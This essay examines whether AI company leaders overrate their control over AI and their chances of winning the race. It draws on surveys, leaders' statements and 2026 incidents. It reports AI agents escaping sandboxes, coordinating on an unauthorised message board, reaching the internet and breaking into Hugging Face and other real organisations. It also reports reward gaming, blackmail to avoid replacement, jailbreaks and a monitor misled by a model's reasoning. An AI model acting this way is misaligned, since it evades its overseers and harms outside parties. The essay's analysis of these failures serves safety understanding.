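| Elon Musk, xAI | In June 2025, thought the result would "most likely" be good | In June 2025, said AI was coming whatever he did, so he would rather take part |
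| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | – | In August 2026, favoured speeding up American innovation and slowing rivals |

People under a simple illusion of control would not give estimates like these. If Amodei was counting only catastrophes caused by losing control, his estimate implies that c, the chance of keeping control, is between 0.75 and 0.9. If he was also counting misuse, c would be higher. With the illustrative values in the worked example, a company prefers a mutual pause to building alone when c is below 0.875, so it could prefer either option within Amodei's range. Legg gave such a wide range that he was clearly not too certain.

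*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that the heads of AI companies underrate the risk from AI even when they say it is large. It compares them with a builder who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of trouble at 20%. The essay suggests that people give a number like that when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. Structural engineers aim to keep the chance of a serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, yet AI researchers have grown used to discussing double-digit percentage chances of disaster. The essay attributes this mainly to optimism and to a culture that has come to treat extreme risk as normal.

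Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that some leaders don't quite believe what they say about the danger. Before he helped found OpenAI, one of them remarked that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". People who expected their own families to die would presumably sound more upset. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a leader who states a c of 0.8 may feel that it is nearly 1, and may make decisions based on that feeling. This explanation is hard to test, since any calm statement about risk would fit it. Yudkowsky and Soares also think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and by that standard almost every developer's estimate is too hopeful.

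Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it was not ready and would have to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including security and alignment. Acting on such worries, it discarded three days of training on one model in February 2026 after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month.

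### What researchers told a survey

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of expert opinion in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance that AI systems would be seeking power by 2043.

The survey answers depended on the wording. Researchers who were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a median answer of 5%. A different group, asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcomes, gave a median of 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any catastrophe caused by inability to control advanced AI is also one caused by AI advances. No researcher necessarily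 contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that few had firm estimates.

These figures also don't give a value for c, because the questions were about the overall likelihood of a catastrophe. A researcher who doubted that anyone would build superintelligence could give a low answer while thinking it uncontrollable. The survey does show that Amodei's estimate was higher than most researchers', although he runs a company in the race. If developers as a group suffer from an illusion of control, he is not a typical case.

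### What they said about leading

Company heads rarely put a number on their chance of winning, and they direct much of what they say about the race at governments. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". One official who heard Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

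Transformer, which collected these examples, accepts that some of the people involved mean what they say. (It discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic.) Whether or not they do, such lobbying is weak evidence that developers overrate their chance of winning. A company that wants public money or lighter regulation has to argue that it might lose without them, so its public statements probably make its chance of winning sound lower than its directors believe it is.

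Governments are more boastful. Trump announced in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. But American officials have disagreed about what winning means. Advisers to the previous president, Joe Biden, feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. An official who defines winning as selling more chips and software may be overconfident about those sales without having any view on who will build superintelligence first or whether anyone could control it.

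Chinese plans contain even less about a race to superintelligence. In 2017 the government set out to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its later AI+ Initiative promotes the use of AI across industry and does not mention AGI, while the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" towards it. Several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, but with far less money than their American rivals. The government could be keeping its real plans secret, but Transformer reports no sign that it has begun to concentrate computing power in a national project. A state-led attempt at AGI would need such a project, and it would be hard to hide.

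### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI gives its models difficult hacking problems to learn what they can do and what safeguards they will need. The models work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to contain their actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, had set up controls to keep the agents off the internet, and had intended to isolate most agents from one another. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning during much of their training and everyday use inside the company, but not during these tests. It had also left out many of the protections that it builds into its public products.

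The isolation failed. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws, passed messages to each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for ways to score well on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, during the week it examined, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were using a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

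OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table combines OpenAI's account with the one in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; around this time an OpenAI team sees both kinds of behaviour |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
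| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and later rebuilds the affected software |
| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it connects this to Hugging Face |

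OpenAI took 55 days from an agent's first unauthorised use of the internet, and nine days from the break-in, to understand what its agents were doing. It learned part of the story by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

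Some of this looks like overconfidence. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, yet they let the test continue, as if the agents could do no serious harm. The decision to resume testing in July is harder to judge. The failure there was that the people in charge of the response were never warned about what their colleagues had seen in May, and without that warning they may have had good reason to think they had fixed the problem.

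People outside the company had also underestimated the agents. One of the outside investigators titled her Planned Obsolescence essay on the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, although she had no product to defend and works for an organisation that studies such dangers. The agents may simply have been more capable than almost anyone had realised, so OpenAI's mistake need not have come from the psychology of people who build AI.

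OpenAI's containment of a current model running with reduced safeguards failed, but OpenAI did not lose control in the sense used for c. It stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible, and the damage was limited. The failure provides little direct evidence about superintelligence, but it gives anyone whose confidence rested on sandboxes a reason to be less confident.

### Anthropic's faulty test environments

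Anthropic's containment failed for a simpler reason. An outside partner had built hacking exercises with instructions telling Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. In April it had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and in most cases Anthropic checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Perhaps nobody there had thought to estimate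 the risk from a partner's test environment.

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to discover its incidents. The earliest of the three it disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Casar's office complained in its letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents".

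Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It later called such claims too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 case and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

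The July account was more comforting than the corrected one, because an open internet connection is easier to fix than a reckless model. Anthropic published the correction itself and blames the error on its haste to disclose, which is plausible.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No catastrophe has happened, so "very low" may have been correct. But Anthropic based that rating on an incomplete record, because the January break-in had already taken place and nobody at the company found out until August.

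A risk rating can stay the same while the company's confidence in it falls. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models did so well on its best tests that it could no longer learn much from the scores.

### The slowdown that followed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for getting results, on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) compared this step with OpenAI's in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. By September, Axios was reporting in *AI's agent containment problem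 is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments.

That month Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed, among other measures, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic adopted this proposal without waiting for others. According to *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* (Mills, 2026), Altman said he was open to slowing down voluntarily along with other leading companies.

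Another OpenAI model then escaped. The internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. OpenAI had been strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring since July, and in August it had said some research was slowly resuming under the new controls. If its engineers thought these controls were enough, they had again overestimated their safeguards.

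On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company would also wait 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve the next one. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards required at each step. They argued that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control if people no longer understood its decisions.

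### Whether confidence in control and in leading fell together

Confidence in control seems to have fallen, at least for current systems. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Pauses are better evidence of this than words because they cost money, and OpenAI said that it also lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. Amodei said that the winter delay was not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving model capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

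But a company as sure of its control as before might have slowed down in much the same way to satisfy prosecutors and investors. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, so it could afford a delay, and its new shareholders had much to lose from a scandal. The delay is also only partial, because smaller experiments are continuing.

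The companies' statements about binding rules are more informative, because directors who overrated both their control and their chance of winning would oppose a halt that applied to everyone. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way of coordinating the pace of development "as soon as possible", and Amodei now wants the rules written into federal law. These positions fit a company that thinks the risk is real and races because others do. But nobody has yet offered these companies a binding halt with inspectors.

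There is no similar sign that confidence in leading has fallen. Trump made his claim about leading China in mid-September, after both companies had disclosed their break-ins. The evidence about the companies' own confidence is thin and mixed. OpenAI wants common standards so that firms that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster ones, which suggests that it worries about being overtaken. Anthropic was willing to lose at least six weeks of pre-training, even though the lead in AI has recently changed hands about every seven weeks. It may trust its lead, care less about it than before, or expect rivals to slow down too.

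The incidents revealed much about sandboxes and monitoring but almost nothing about who was ahead. If anything, they gave each company reason to think its main rival would be busy with repairs.

### How controllable AI is

People who have studied the same incidents disagree about how controllable AI is, and therefore about whether the remaining confidence is too high. MIRI's memo makes the pessimistic case. Developers grow their models through automated training instead of designing them line by line, so when a model misbehaves they can only patch the symptoms by trial and error. In 2025, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. Musk complained that adjusting the instructions did not fix the underlying problem. Users can get every model to ignore its restrictions, often within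 hours of its release. In one set of experiments, models from all developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

Most of these cases show that developers can't reliably shape how a model behaves, but not that they can't stop one. xAI patched Grok, though clumsily, and the blackmail happened in staged scenarios. Someone who defines control as the ability to shut a model down could accept every item in the memo and still give a high c for today's systems. For superintelligence, the memo relies on the further argument that people cannot supervise something much smarter than they are. OpenAI's researchers made the same argument in 2023.

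The developers reply that better methods already exist and that they had failed to apply them. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reports that its new real-time monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. It also says that its models acted alone, never tried to hide what they were doing and never pursued goals beyond the exercise they had been set.

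This evidence deserves weight, but the developers gathered it after they knew what to look for. OpenAI tuned some of its monitoring to the kinds of behaviour its investigation had found, so that monitoring is a weaker test for new kinds. Another type of monitor at Anthropic would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In a simulated version of that case, newer Claude models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't know how well a simulation predicts what the models would do in reality.

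Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks both sides are arguing about something that isn't coming. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that nobody knows how to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, and that if one is possible at all, it is many technical innovations away. He sees the Hugging Face attack as plain negligence, like sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects such carelessness to cause more hacking and disruption, but not extinction.

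If Newport is right, the developers' main illusion is that they are close to winning the race. In his view, current methods won't get any of them to the great prize they expect, and believing in it makes them careless about ordinary harm. His essay asserts that the obstacles are large without saying what they are. One reader replied that frontier models had scored below 2% on a hard reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Another doubted that such tests measure intelligence. Whether or not they do, a confident claim about what AI won't do soon needs more support than Newport gives it.

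People also use "overconfident" loosely, to mean that someone is wrong. A researcher who expects early AGI to help solve the problem of controlling later systems may be mistaken without being too sure of herself in general. If everyone who builds AI lowered all their estimates a little, their decisions about safety might hardly change. Some of their mistakes may come from too little confidence, as when a developer puts off preparing for future systems because she feels too unsure what they will be like.

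The incidents of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI put too much trust in a sandbox and Anthropic overlooked a supplier, which are specific mistakes with specific remedies. Both companies trusted their containment too much, as one would expect if they had an illusion of control. But a company that was too cautious and kept a harmless model contained for months would have had no incident to report.
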